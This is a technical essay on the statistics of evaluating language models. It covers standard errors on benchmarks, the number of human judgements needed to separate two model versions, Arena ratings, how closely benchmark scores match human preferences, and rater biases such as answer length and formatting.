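Benchmark scores are often reported without error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so a score has a standard error. For a score *s* on *n* questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 84 percent on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points.

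Miller uses two fictional models to show how counting benchmark wins can mislead. One leads by 2.5 points on MATH, and the other leads by about 3 points on both HumanEval and MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics. Only the lead on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, is statistically significant. HumanEval is small, and MGSM's 2,500 questions are translations of 250 problems, so they contain much less independent information than 2,500 different problems would.

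Treating related questions as independent can make a test's results look far more precise than they are. DROP asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

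An evaluator can reduce noise by subtracting the two models' scores question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point gap with 80 percent power takes 969 questions. The example assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 for the difference, but Miller uses 1/9. With 1/12, the test needs about 727 questions, though the recommendation that a new test have at least 1,000 is still reasonable. Averaging several answers to each question also reduces noise. Under the same assumptions, a test of 198 questions can detect a gap of about 13 points with one answer per question and about 7 points with ten.

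Scores vary even when the questions stay the same, because a model may answer differently each time. Over three runs of 14 models, Lambert reports a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so two equal models could differ by 4 points on GPQA. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, averaging ten runs reduced the standard deviation to 0.29. As a rule, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise.

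### What raises the number of judgements?

Ties increase the number of prompts the evaluator needs. If a share *t* of judgements are ties, getting *n* decisive judgements takes *n*/(1 − *t*) in total, so the 263 decisive judgements required for a 60 percent win rate become 329 if 20 percent are ties and 657 if 60 percent are. Counting ties as half a win doesn't change the total, because the smaller margin is offset by the smaller variance of each verdict.

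In November 2026, Arena listed 20,779 votes involving Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 15,792 in its table without ties, so about 24 percent were ties. Dropping ties widened the gap between the second and eighth models from 21 points to 28, but it also widened Argon's interval from ±5 to ±7, so the evidence for a difference was no stronger.

Careless raters increase the number of judgements needed more than ties do. Suppose a rater reports the wrong answer with probability ε, regardless of which model is better. The margin then shrinks from δ to (1 − 2ε)δ, and *n* grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.2 this factor is 2.8, so a comparison that would need 263 careful judgements needs about 730. If two raters made such errors independently and had no real differences of taste, an error rate of 18 percent would make them agree 70 percent of the time, about the level reported in *Which Prompts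 Make The Difference?* Some disagreement does reflect taste, so 18 percent is an upper estimate for those raters. The correction is unnecessary when planning from a win rate measured with real raters, because their errors have already reduced it.

Extra raters on the same prompt add less information than extra prompts do. With *k* raters per prompt and a correlation ρ between their verdicts,

effective number of judgements = total judgements / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

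If three people judge each of 300 prompts and ρ is 0.5, their 900 judgements are worth 450 independent ones. Adding more raters could not raise that above 600. One judgement on each of 900 prompts would be worth the full 900, so when the goal is to separate two models, repeated rating makes sense mainly if prompts are scarce.

A weak correlation across the whole evaluation is a more serious problem. An ambiguous instruction, for example, might give every pair of verdicts a correlation of 0.001. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that any number of judgements would then carry no more information than 1,000 independent ones, which is fewer than the 1,051 needed to detect a 55 percent win rate.

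Comparing two versions through a third model also takes more judgements than comparing them directly. On 350 general prompts, Cohere's polished model scored 7.2 points higher against GPT-4o than the earlier checkpoint did. The standard error of that rise is as much as 3.8 points if the errors in the two runs are independent, so the result is borderline. A direct comparison on the same prompts would have used half the judgements and had half the variance. To match that precision through GPT-4o, Cohere would have needed four times as many judgements as the direct comparison.

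### How close are real pairs of models?

Lee applied the sample-size formula to votes from Arena and to human judgements on MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 prompts. The analysis covers 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena and 15 pairs on MT-Bench. The numbers in brackets are the decisive judgements needed for 90 percent power:

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 0.321 (26) | 0.285 (32) |
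| Margin at the 25th percentile | 0.190 (73) | 0.187 (75) |
| Margin at the 10th percentile | 0.082 (395) | 0.047 (1,175) |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 3 of 15 (20.0%) |
| Median margin among those pairs | 0.072 (506) | 0.037 (1,878) |

A median margin of 0.321 means that people preferred the better model 82 percent of the time, which an evaluator could detect with a few dozen judgements. Lee attributes these large margins partly to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tended to accumulate more votes. Closely matched models are harder to separate, and they are the most like successive versions of an assistant. Voters also declared more ties in these pairs, at a median of 21.1 percent of votes compared with 11.4 percent for all the Arena pairs.

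More voting did not eliminate the near ties. Lee found a rank correlation of 0.93 between margins after the first 50 votes and final margins. Margins were also 0.10 or less in 14.2 percent of comparisons between image generators and in 41 percent of pairs on a site where people run the models' code before voting. Those two shares are less reliable, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. At ten votes, two equal models would show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time.

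Lee also argues that curated prompts such as MT-Bench's make differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. When Lee drew equal numbers of judgements from each source, the MT-Bench differences were easier to distinguish from chance. However, the margins in the table are slightly smaller on MT-Bench than on Arena, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Lee attributes MT-Bench's advantage to results varying about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena. Nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so this figure mixes variation between prompts with variation between voters.

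According to Lee, an evaluator also gains little by concentrating on the most revealing kinds of prompt. The information from each judgement is roughly proportional to the square of the margin for that kind of prompt, so moving judgements between kinds with similar margins gains nothing. Lee proves that, in the worst case, no allocation is substantially better than spreading judgements in proportion to how common each kind is. A two-stage method that first tries every kind of prompt and then focuses on those with the largest margins raised average power on MT-Bench only from 6.7 to 8.1 percent.

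Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, had more success with a different goal, which was to estimate the number of prompts on which one model's chance of winning exceeded a set level. They compared two small OpenAI models on MT-Bench's 80 prompts, allowing for the fact that a model may win on a prompt in one run and lose in the next. By choosing each prompt according to how much uncertainty it would remove, they needed less than half as many generated answers as they would have by spreading them evenly across prompts. This method saves answers on prompts where the winner is already obvious, but it does not increase a small overall margin.

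Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. If the pilot's margin is 0.05 or less, the full evaluation will need around 1,000 judgements or more, and an evaluator who can't afford them should use a more focused test or report that the comparison lacked power. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56 percent, which implies about 731 judgements, but the interval around that win rate runs from 42 to 70 percent. If the true win rate were 70 percent, 66 judgements would be enough, and if it were 50 percent, no number would be. A pilot can therefore identify a very large difference, but it is too noisy to set the sample size. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest win rate that would change the decision to release the model.

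Lee's study is a single-author preprint based on 34 pairs from Arena and 15 from MT-Bench, so the 17.6 percent figure represents only six Arena pairs. The 10th-percentile margin on Arena is 0.082 in the main analysis but 0.133 in an appendix on ties. The estimates of how often models are nearly tied are therefore much less secure than the formula, which is standard statistics and doesn't depend on Lee's results.

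Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that 50 news articles are enough to establish which model people prefer. This seems to contradict Lee, but their test doesn't show that the preference would hold for new articles. They had people rank summaries of 100 articles from each of three sources, then repeatedly drew sets of 50 from those same articles, and the winner never changed. That agreement shows only that the smaller sets resemble the articles they were drawn from. By the formula, GPT-4's 79 percent win rate against StableLM on one source takes only about 31 judgements to establish, but StableLM's 54 percent win rate against FlanT5 would take over 1,600 independent judgements.

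### One score for each model

With many models, it is inefficient to analyse every pair separately. The Bradley–Terry model instead calculates the probability that A beats B from the gap between their scores, *s*_A and *s*_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)/400))

A gap of 400 points means the higher-scored model has ten-to-one odds of winning, and equal scores mean an even chance. A program fits the scores by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps matter, since adding 50 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

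This scale comes from the Elo system used in chess, which updates two players' ratings after each game. LMSYS's announcement of Arena, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), calculated Elo ratings from the 4,700 valid votes collected in the site's first week. Arena now uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is fitted to all the votes at once. This suits language models better than chess players, because a fixed version of a model does not improve with practice, so the order of its matches should not affect its score.

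Combining this formula with the one for sample size converts a gap in scores into the votes needed to confirm it:

| Gap in points | Expected win rate | Direct comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 134 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 514 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,180 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 50,700 |

### Nine versions of one small model

The best test of whether votes can separate similar models is in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which examined which of nine reward models would produce the best assistant. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Every reward model scored these same answers and selected a preferred and a rejected one for each prompt. The researchers then trained one variant of the Llama model on each reward model's choices, using direct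 preference optimization, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The variants differed only in which reward model had chosen their training pairs.

The nine variants and three unmodified Llama models competed only with each other on Arena for six days in September 2024. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, about 2,032 for each model and 190 for each pair. The scores of the variants and their starting model were:

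| Reward model | Score | 95% interval | Expected win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 55.4% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 54.4% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 53.7% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 53.2% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 51.6% |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 49.7% |
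| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49.3% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 49.3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 49.1% |

The first four variants have intervals entirely above the starting model's, so training with those reward models produced answers that people liked better. On this evidence, the other five can't be distinguished from the starting model. The size of the reward model did not predict the order, since the one with 340 billion parameters came last and one with 8 billion came second. The order among the top four is also uncertain because their intervals all overlap.

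By the formula, confirming the best variant's 55.4 percent win rate against the starting model takes about 885 direct votes, but that pair received only about 190. The experiment still worked because votes against shared opponents count too. If A beats C more often than B does, that suggests A is better than B. When 12 closely matched models are all compared with each other equally often, the Bradley–Terry model provides about six times as much information about each pair as its direct votes alone, equivalent here to about 1,100 direct votes. Collecting that many for each of the 66 pairs separately would have taken about 73,000 votes. This reduction in votes depends on the assumption that a single score describes each model, and it doesn't help a developer who has only two versions to compare.

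### How close are the leading models?

By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its general text category. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives these figures for November 23 to 29:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
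| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

The top two models are 7 points apart, which corresponds to a 51 percent win rate for the leader. Confirming that gap would take about 25,900 direct comparisons. Today's top ten models are all within 26 points of each other, so people would be expected to prefer the first to the tenth in only about 54 percent of decisive votes. The median Arena pair in Lee's analysis was about 265 points apart.

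Halving the width of a model's interval takes roughly four times as many votes. On one of Arena's narrower leaderboards, a model with 605 votes had an interval of ±25, one with 2,927 had ±12 and one with 14,330 had ±6.

A more specific task can separate the same companies' models much better. On another Arena leaderboard, visitors judge websites that the models have built, and the scores also come from the Bradley–Terry model, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. In the same week of November, the first model there led the third by 49 points, almost twice the gap between first and tenth place in the general category. About 535 direct votes would be enough to confirm a 49-point lead. A developer who knows what a model is for can therefore save many judgements by testing it on that work, if the versions differ most there.

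### What do the judgements cost?

Arena's voters are unpaid, but a developer usually has to hire raters. Shaib and colleagues paid seven professional proofreaders $325 each to read 100 news articles and rank three summaries of every one. The work took 10 to 13 hours, or about 7 minutes and $3.25 per article. The proofreaders also checked for factual errors and answered other questions, so a simple choice between two chat answers should be quicker. Taking $3.25 and 7 minutes as a cautious price for one judgement, and assuming 20 percent ties, gives the following costs:

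| True win rate | Decisive judgements | Total judgements | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 83 | 10 | $270 |
| 60% | 263 | 329 | 38 | $1,070 |
| 55% | 1,051 | 1,314 | 153 | $4,270 |
| 52% | 6,570 | 8,210 | 958 | $26,700 |
| 51% | 26,300 | 32,800 | 3,830 | $107,000 |

Working in parallel at 7 minutes per prompt, Cohere's 65 or so annotators could finish 800 prompts in about an hour and a half. Specialist judgements cost more. If a lawyer or programmer charges $100 an hour and needs 20 minutes per judgement, the comparison that cost $1,070 in the table would cost about $11,000. A model judge would remove most of this expense, but it makes errors of its own.

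These sums are small compared with the cost of the training being evaluated, but not compared with the cost of running an existing benchmark of short questions. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* puts the cost of training with a reward model or model judge at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. IT之家's table lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If each question takes 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, running 10,500 questions on two models at that price costs about $460, which is less than the cost of 150 human judgements. That many questions is enough to detect a one-point gain in accuracy, which is useful if the training was meant to improve accuracy.

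Lambert reports that a thorough run of a modern set of tests on long tasks with tools can cost more than $100,000, about the same as the human judgements needed to confirm a 51 percent win rate.

Building a new benchmark can also be expensive, because experts now have to write and check difficult questions. If one specialist takes an hour to write each question and another takes half an hour to check it, both at $60 an hour, a test of 1,000 questions costs $90,000. That would pay for 84 preference comparisons of 329 judgements each. The benchmark can be the better investment for a developer who will test hundreds of versions for the same skill, since each further run costs only computing time. Hiring raters is much cheaper for a developer who has only a few versions to test and no suitable benchmark.

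## Do human preferences and benchmark scores rank models the same way?

Human preferences and benchmark scores usually rank models the same way when the models differ greatly in size or ability, but they agree much less reliably when the models are similar, such as two versions of one assistant. Most research on the question has compared dissimilar models, so it may overstate the agreement a developer will find when comparing versions of its own model.

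Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, conclude that cheap automated scores can predict expensive human ratings surprisingly well. Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* argues instead that benchmarks measure real-world value poorly and that leading laboratories treat human evaluation as their gold standard. Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it gains when developers distrust benchmarks.

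Surge AI criticizes benchmarks partly because their answer keys contain mistakes. It estimates that 30 percent of the answers to chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert test, are likely wrong. Such errors weaken a benchmark but don't necessarily change how it ranks models. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 60 and 50 percent. If the key is wrong on a random 30 percent of questions and neither model ever matches a wrong key, they score 42 and 35 percent. The better model still leads, though confirming its lead takes about 43 percent more questions. Surge AI also points out that no multiple-choice test can measure how well a model writes poetry. But models that write better poems might also score higher on multiple-choice tests, and only data on both can show whether they do.

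Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation. For benchmark scores *x* and human scores *y* of the same models,

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The value is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' positions in the two rankings.

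### Four sizes of Llama 2

Schaeffer and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Paid raters compared each model with GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, using 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. At least three people judged each pair of conversations, and 2,104 people took part in all. The researchers averaged the ratings into 55 human scores per model, covering areas such as code and writing, as well as their subdivisions. They then correlated each human score with each of 160 benchmark scores.

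Most of the correlations between human and benchmark scores were strong and positive. HellaSwag and parts of MMLU, such as its nutrition and sociology questions, were among the best predictors. The human scores for safety, adversarial dishonesty and adversarial harmfulness correlated negatively with most benchmarks. The human scores for language assistance and open question answering were uncorrelated with most benchmarks, even though several of the benchmarks were question-answering tests.

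These 8,800 correlations all come from the same four models. With four models and two unrelated, normally distributed scores, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one in ten will exceed 0.8 by chance. A single correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

Model size, unlike luck, can explain why so many of the correlations were high and positive. The four models had the same amount of pre-training data and the same kind of post-training, but differed in size. Larger models know more, and raters also tend to prefer their answers, so scores on almost any test of knowledge will rise with almost any human score. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together among children aged 4 to 12, yet height is a poor guide to vocabulary among eight-year-olds. Size may explain the negative correlations too. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models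 may break safety rules more easily, or that existing safety benchmarks may be poor.

The researchers also looked for structure in the table of correlations using singular value decomposition, which finds the independent patterns needed to reproduce a table of numbers. They found three, and interpreted the main one as general ability and the others as subtler factors such as safety. But with only four models there can be at most three patterns, and random numbers would also have produced three. This is because the formula for *r* uses only each model's distance from the average, and the four distances always add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth.

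The predictions by Schaeffer and colleagues have a similar weakness. They fitted a linear formula with about 150 benchmark scores as inputs to three of the models, then used it to predict the human scores of the fourth, mostly with good accuracy. With so many weights and only three models, a large number of formulas fit the training data perfectly. If benchmark scores and human scores both rise steadily with model size, many of those formulas will also place the 13-billion-parameter model between its neighbours. The number of parameters alone might have predicted the human scores just as accurately. The researchers warn against reading too much into predictions from so few models.

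### Collections of unlike models

Strong correlations also appear among models from different companies. *LiveBench* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.91 between scores on its regularly renewed questions and scores on Arena. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did noticeably better on Arena than on LiveBench, possibly because people liked their style. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), annotators compared unnamed models' answers to 47 translated questions. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.86 with an exam benchmark and 0.80 with a test of word definitions. The models ranged from large commercial systems to Google's much smaller Gemma 2 27B, which the annotators rated above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

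Even with a wide range of models, a benchmark can fail to rank them as people do if it tests the wrong thing. For the Basque arena, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* reports rank correlations above 0.80 between votes and average scores on Basque benchmarks. Spanish benchmarks had no correlation with the votes on average, and some English and Spanish ones had large negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque could weaken its other languages. The best predictors were mostly tests written in Basque rather than translated from English.

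*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) examined how researchers validate a new benchmark by correlating it with an established one. Another version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, covers more than 40 benchmarks and reports that overlooked choices of method can significantly change the result. The choice of models can be one of these, as a recent study of voice assistants illustrates.

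*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) had 776 people each hold a ten-minute spoken conversation with one of seven systems and rate it on a six-point scale. It also tested the systems on 40 benchmark tasks with about 16,000 items. Average benchmark scores and overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.85. Seven systems give only a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.27 to 0.98, and people rated single conversations rather than comparing systems.

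The correlation depends heavily on the weakest system. Without that system, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.72. Among the four best-liked systems it is only 0.18, though four systems are too few to estimate a correlation. Two of the four, GPT-4o-audio and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, had the same benchmark score of 0.575, but people gave them average ratings of 4.98 and 4.21. The benchmarks hardly tested what users complained about most. Among dissatisfied participants, 42.8 percent complained of robotic speech and only 8.7 percent of poor speech recognition.

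Gan and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts satisfaction from 100 selected benchmark items, and report a correlation of 0.978. However, each time they fitted the formula to six systems, they calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six used for fitting. They acknowledge that this inflates the figure and use it only to compare formulas. The 100 items gave a higher correlation than the full benchmark, which gave 0.949.

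### How a wide range of models creates agreement

A small invented data set shows how the same benchmark can look excellent or useless. Suppose a company has three base models and makes four post-trained versions of each. Every cell gives a version's benchmark score, then its win rate against a fixed competitor, both in percent:

| Base model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
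| Small | 48, 29 | 49, 21 | 51, 21 | 52, 29 |
| Medium | 58, 48 | 59, 39 | 61, 51 | 62, 42 |
| Large | 68, 61 | 69, 69 | 71, 69 | 72, 61 |

The correlation between benchmark score and human preference win rate is 0.95 across all twelve models, but exactly zero within each row. A team that picked the large version with the best benchmark score would get a model with a win rate of 61 percent, while two other versions reach 69 percent.

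The overall correlation combines the correlation between base models with the correlation within them:

*r* = *r*_between × √(*B*ₓ*B*ᵧ) + *r*_within × √((1 − *B*ₓ)(1 − *B*ᵧ))

Here *B*ₓ is the share of the variance in benchmark scores that comes from differences between base models, and *B*ᵧ is the same share for win rates. In this example *B*ₓ is 0.964 and *B*ᵧ is 0.936, so the correlation within base models has a weight of only 0.048. The overall correlation would rise from 0.95 to 0.998 if benchmarks and preferences agreed perfectly within every row, and fall to 0.90 if they disagreed perfectly. A high correlation across a mix of base models can therefore occur whether benchmarks and preferences agree or disagree about versions of the same model.

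A low correlation among similar models doesn't prove that the benchmark measures something else, either. Suppose one straight-line relation holds for all models, with the same scatter around it everywhere. If the benchmark scores in a narrower group have *u* times the standard deviation of those in the full group, the correlation in the narrower group is

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

The correlation between benchmark scores and human preferences falls when models have similar scores, because the differences between the models shrink while the scatter stays the same. Starting from LiveBench's correlation of 0.91, a group of models with a fifth of the spread in scores would have a correlation of 0.40, and a group with a tenth would have 0.21. Versions of one assistant can score very close together, as when GPT-4's exam average rose by only 0.3 points after RLHF.

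### Thousands of models, but no human raters

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often total benchmark scores put two models in the preferred order, using the answers of 4,364 models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, ranked by helpfulness, the scores matched the preferred order for 54 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The rank correlation was 0.15 with a margin of error of 0.165, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

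They then gave every question its own weight. A model's new score *s* is the weighted sum of its results, and for every pair in which the target ranking puts model *i* above model *j*, training tries to reduce

ln(1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

This penalty is large when the benchmark puts the two models in the wrong order. Bradley–Terry models are fitted with the same penalty, but here the scores have to come from benchmark answers. With weights learned only from smaller models, the reweighted benchmark ordered 78 percent of the large-model pairs correctly. Using only the most relevant of the 52 benchmark tasks achieved part of that gain, ordering 67.5 percent correctly.

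Gutierrez and colleagues simulated these preferences with reward models rather than collecting them from people. The reward models scored each model's answers to the prompts of IFEval, the test of instructions that a program can verify. The results depend on the reward model. The 54 and 78 percent figures come from one called ArmoRM. With another helpfulness reward model, the total score ordered 48 percent of pairs correctly and the reweighted score 62 percent, which was no better than the most relevant single task. In Frick and colleagues' experiment on Arena, voters did not clearly prefer the variant trained on ArmoRM's choices to the model it started from. ArmoRM may therefore rank models differently than people would, particularly when the models are similar.

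Reweighting also needs more data than most developers have. The best results required about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. The researchers found that a well-chosen group of about 20 models could be enough, but they identified such groups by checking which ones best predicted the target models. A developer who could check this would already have the preference ranking. The researchers also tried to choose the group in advance, based on the models' families and generations, but this did not work.

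### Ten versions of one base model

The study closest to a developer's situation is Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*. Ten AI agents, each run by a different company's model, had up to six days to post-train the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with 30 billion parameters. Visitors to a research conference and a public website then asked questions of their own and voted between unnamed pairs of the resulting assistants. The researchers also ran 20 benchmarks. To put the scores on one scale they calculated

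progress = 100 × (version's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA's score − base model's score)

where NVIDIA's score belongs to the company's own post-trained version. They used each version's median progress over 12 benchmarks.

Progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 after adjusting for the length and formatting of answers. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could be due to chance. Benchmarks and preferences can therefore agree even when every model has the same base, unlike in the invented example.

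However, these versions differed far more than successive versions of an assistant normally do. Their progress ranged from 32 to 76 percent. Before the adjustment, their ratings spanned 365 points, so the best-liked version should win about 89 percent of votes against the least-liked one. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the best of nine variants had an expected win rate of only 55.4 percent against the model it started from.

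With the adjusted ratings in the published table, ranking the versions by benchmark progress matches the voters' order for 33 of the 45 pairs and reverses it for 11, with one tie. Part of the agreement comes from the version trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came first on both measures. Without it, the rank correlation falls to about 0.6, which can occur by chance with nine models. The voters' second to fifth choices had progress of 47, 42, 52 and 57 percent, so the benchmarks rank the fifth choice above the other three. The voters' order among these four is also uncertain. Only 36 points separate the second from the fifth, and confirming that gap would take nearly 1,000 direct votes, but all the ratings together are based on 795.

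Benchmarks varied widely in how closely their rankings matched the unadjusted human ratings. WildBench, on which a model judge rates answers to chat prompts, had the highest rank correlation, at 0.95. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had 0.82, and the hard science questions of GPQA had 0.77. Two mathematics competitions had 0.10 and −0.30. The version trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 percent on the 2026 AIME, compared with 21.7 percent for NVIDIA's own version with its reasoning mode off, but ranked eighth of ten in the human votes. In 8.6 percent of its arena answers, it reasoned at such length that it ran out of space and the site had to prompt it for a final reply.

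In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The researchers tested the new versions on the same benchmarks and in a new arena, with NVIDIA's version in both arenas as a common reference. The rank correlation between progress and adjusted ratings fell to 0.30. A developer comparing an old version with a new one wants to know how much the model changed. Between the two stages, changes in progress and changes in adjusted rating had a rank correlation of −0.19.

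Two versions account for some of this. The one trained by DeepSeek's model gained 172 points with voters and only 4 points of benchmark progress. The one trained by MiniMax's model gained 68 points with voters and lost 18 on benchmarks, largely because of format. On GPQA, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program needs, compared with 80 before. A developer who saw only the benchmark scores would probably have rejected this version, even though people seem to have liked it better.

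The two kinds of change could still be related despite the correlation of −0.19. With ten models, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5, and chance errors in both arenas and in the benchmarks would hide a moderate relation. Each agent also ran only once, and the two arenas had different voters and questions.

### What a team with two versions can infer

For a team that has an old and a new version of one assistant, the studies support different conclusions:

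| Study | How the models differed | What the team may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Mainly in size | A larger model from the same recipe will probably do better on both measures. Nothing follows about two versions of equal size. |
| Gan and colleagues | In company, design and ability | A much lower benchmark score is a warning. Equal scores do not mean that users will be equally satisfied. |
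| Gutierrez and colleagues | In many ways, all with at least 70 billion parameters | A plain total over several benchmarks may be little better than a guess. A test close to the intended use is a better choice, subject to confirmation with real raters. |
| Huang and colleagues, first stage | Only in post-training, but by a lot | Benchmarks can help to identify a version that is clearly better or worse. They are a weak guide to the order of the rest. |
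| Huang and colleagues, second stage | In three more days of training | A rise or fall on benchmarks is not enough to predict whether people will prefer the new version. |

The team can also test its own benchmark by recording, whenever it runs a human comparison of two versions, whether the benchmark favoured the version that people preferred. If the benchmark picks the preferred version 75 percent of the time, then by the same sample-size formula the team needs about 42 independent pairs of versions to show that the benchmark beats guessing. Each pair needs enough human judgements to establish a winner. Few teams have that many pairs, but even ten comparisons of a team's own versions resemble its next decision more closely than comparisons of hundreds of models from other companies do.

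## What do raters reward besides a better answer?

Raters also reward length, formatting, a warm tone and confident wording, and they miss some errors. Collecting more judgements makes a win rate more precise because random errors cancel out, so repeating the test would change the result little. But a bias that most raters share shifts the win rate in the same direction however many people vote, so a precise win rate may still not be a valid measure of what the evaluator wants to know.

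Suppose a new version of an assistant gives answers that are no better than the old version's but usually longer. Its answer is the longer one on 90 percent of prompts, and raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. The new version's win rate is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 percent. An evaluator who reads this as a gain in quality becomes surer of the mistake as the judgements accumulate:

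| Decisive judgements | Typical 95% interval | Chance of wrongly declaring the new version better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48–68% | 36% |
| 400 | 53–63% | 90% |
| 1,600 | 56–60% | over 99.9% |

The average squared error of the win rate, measured from the true value of 50 percent, is

0.08² + (0.58 × 0.42)/*n*

The first term is the bias and the second is the random error. After about 38 judgements the bias is larger, and collecting more judgements does not reduce it.

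A bias can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the new version's content is better, so it would win 55 percent of the time at equal length, but its answers are shorter, and this lowers its win rate as much as extra length raised it in the first example. It then wins only about 47 percent of the time, and a developer who relies on that figure keeps the old version, which is worse.

### Length and formatting

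LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction for length and formatting that Arena calls style control. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, a program calculates

*z* = (value for A − value for B) / (value for A + value for B)

and rescales the results so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens matter much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens (*z* = 0.33) than when it has 500 (*z* = 0.02). The model is then

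log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Each β is a model's strength and each γ is the effect of one style feature. The program fits them all to the votes at once, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths. These predict who would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

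Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one rescaled unit is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56 percent of the time, and an answer ahead by that much on all four features wins 58 percent. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. An evaluator who corrects for only one feature can therefore confuse its effect with that of another.

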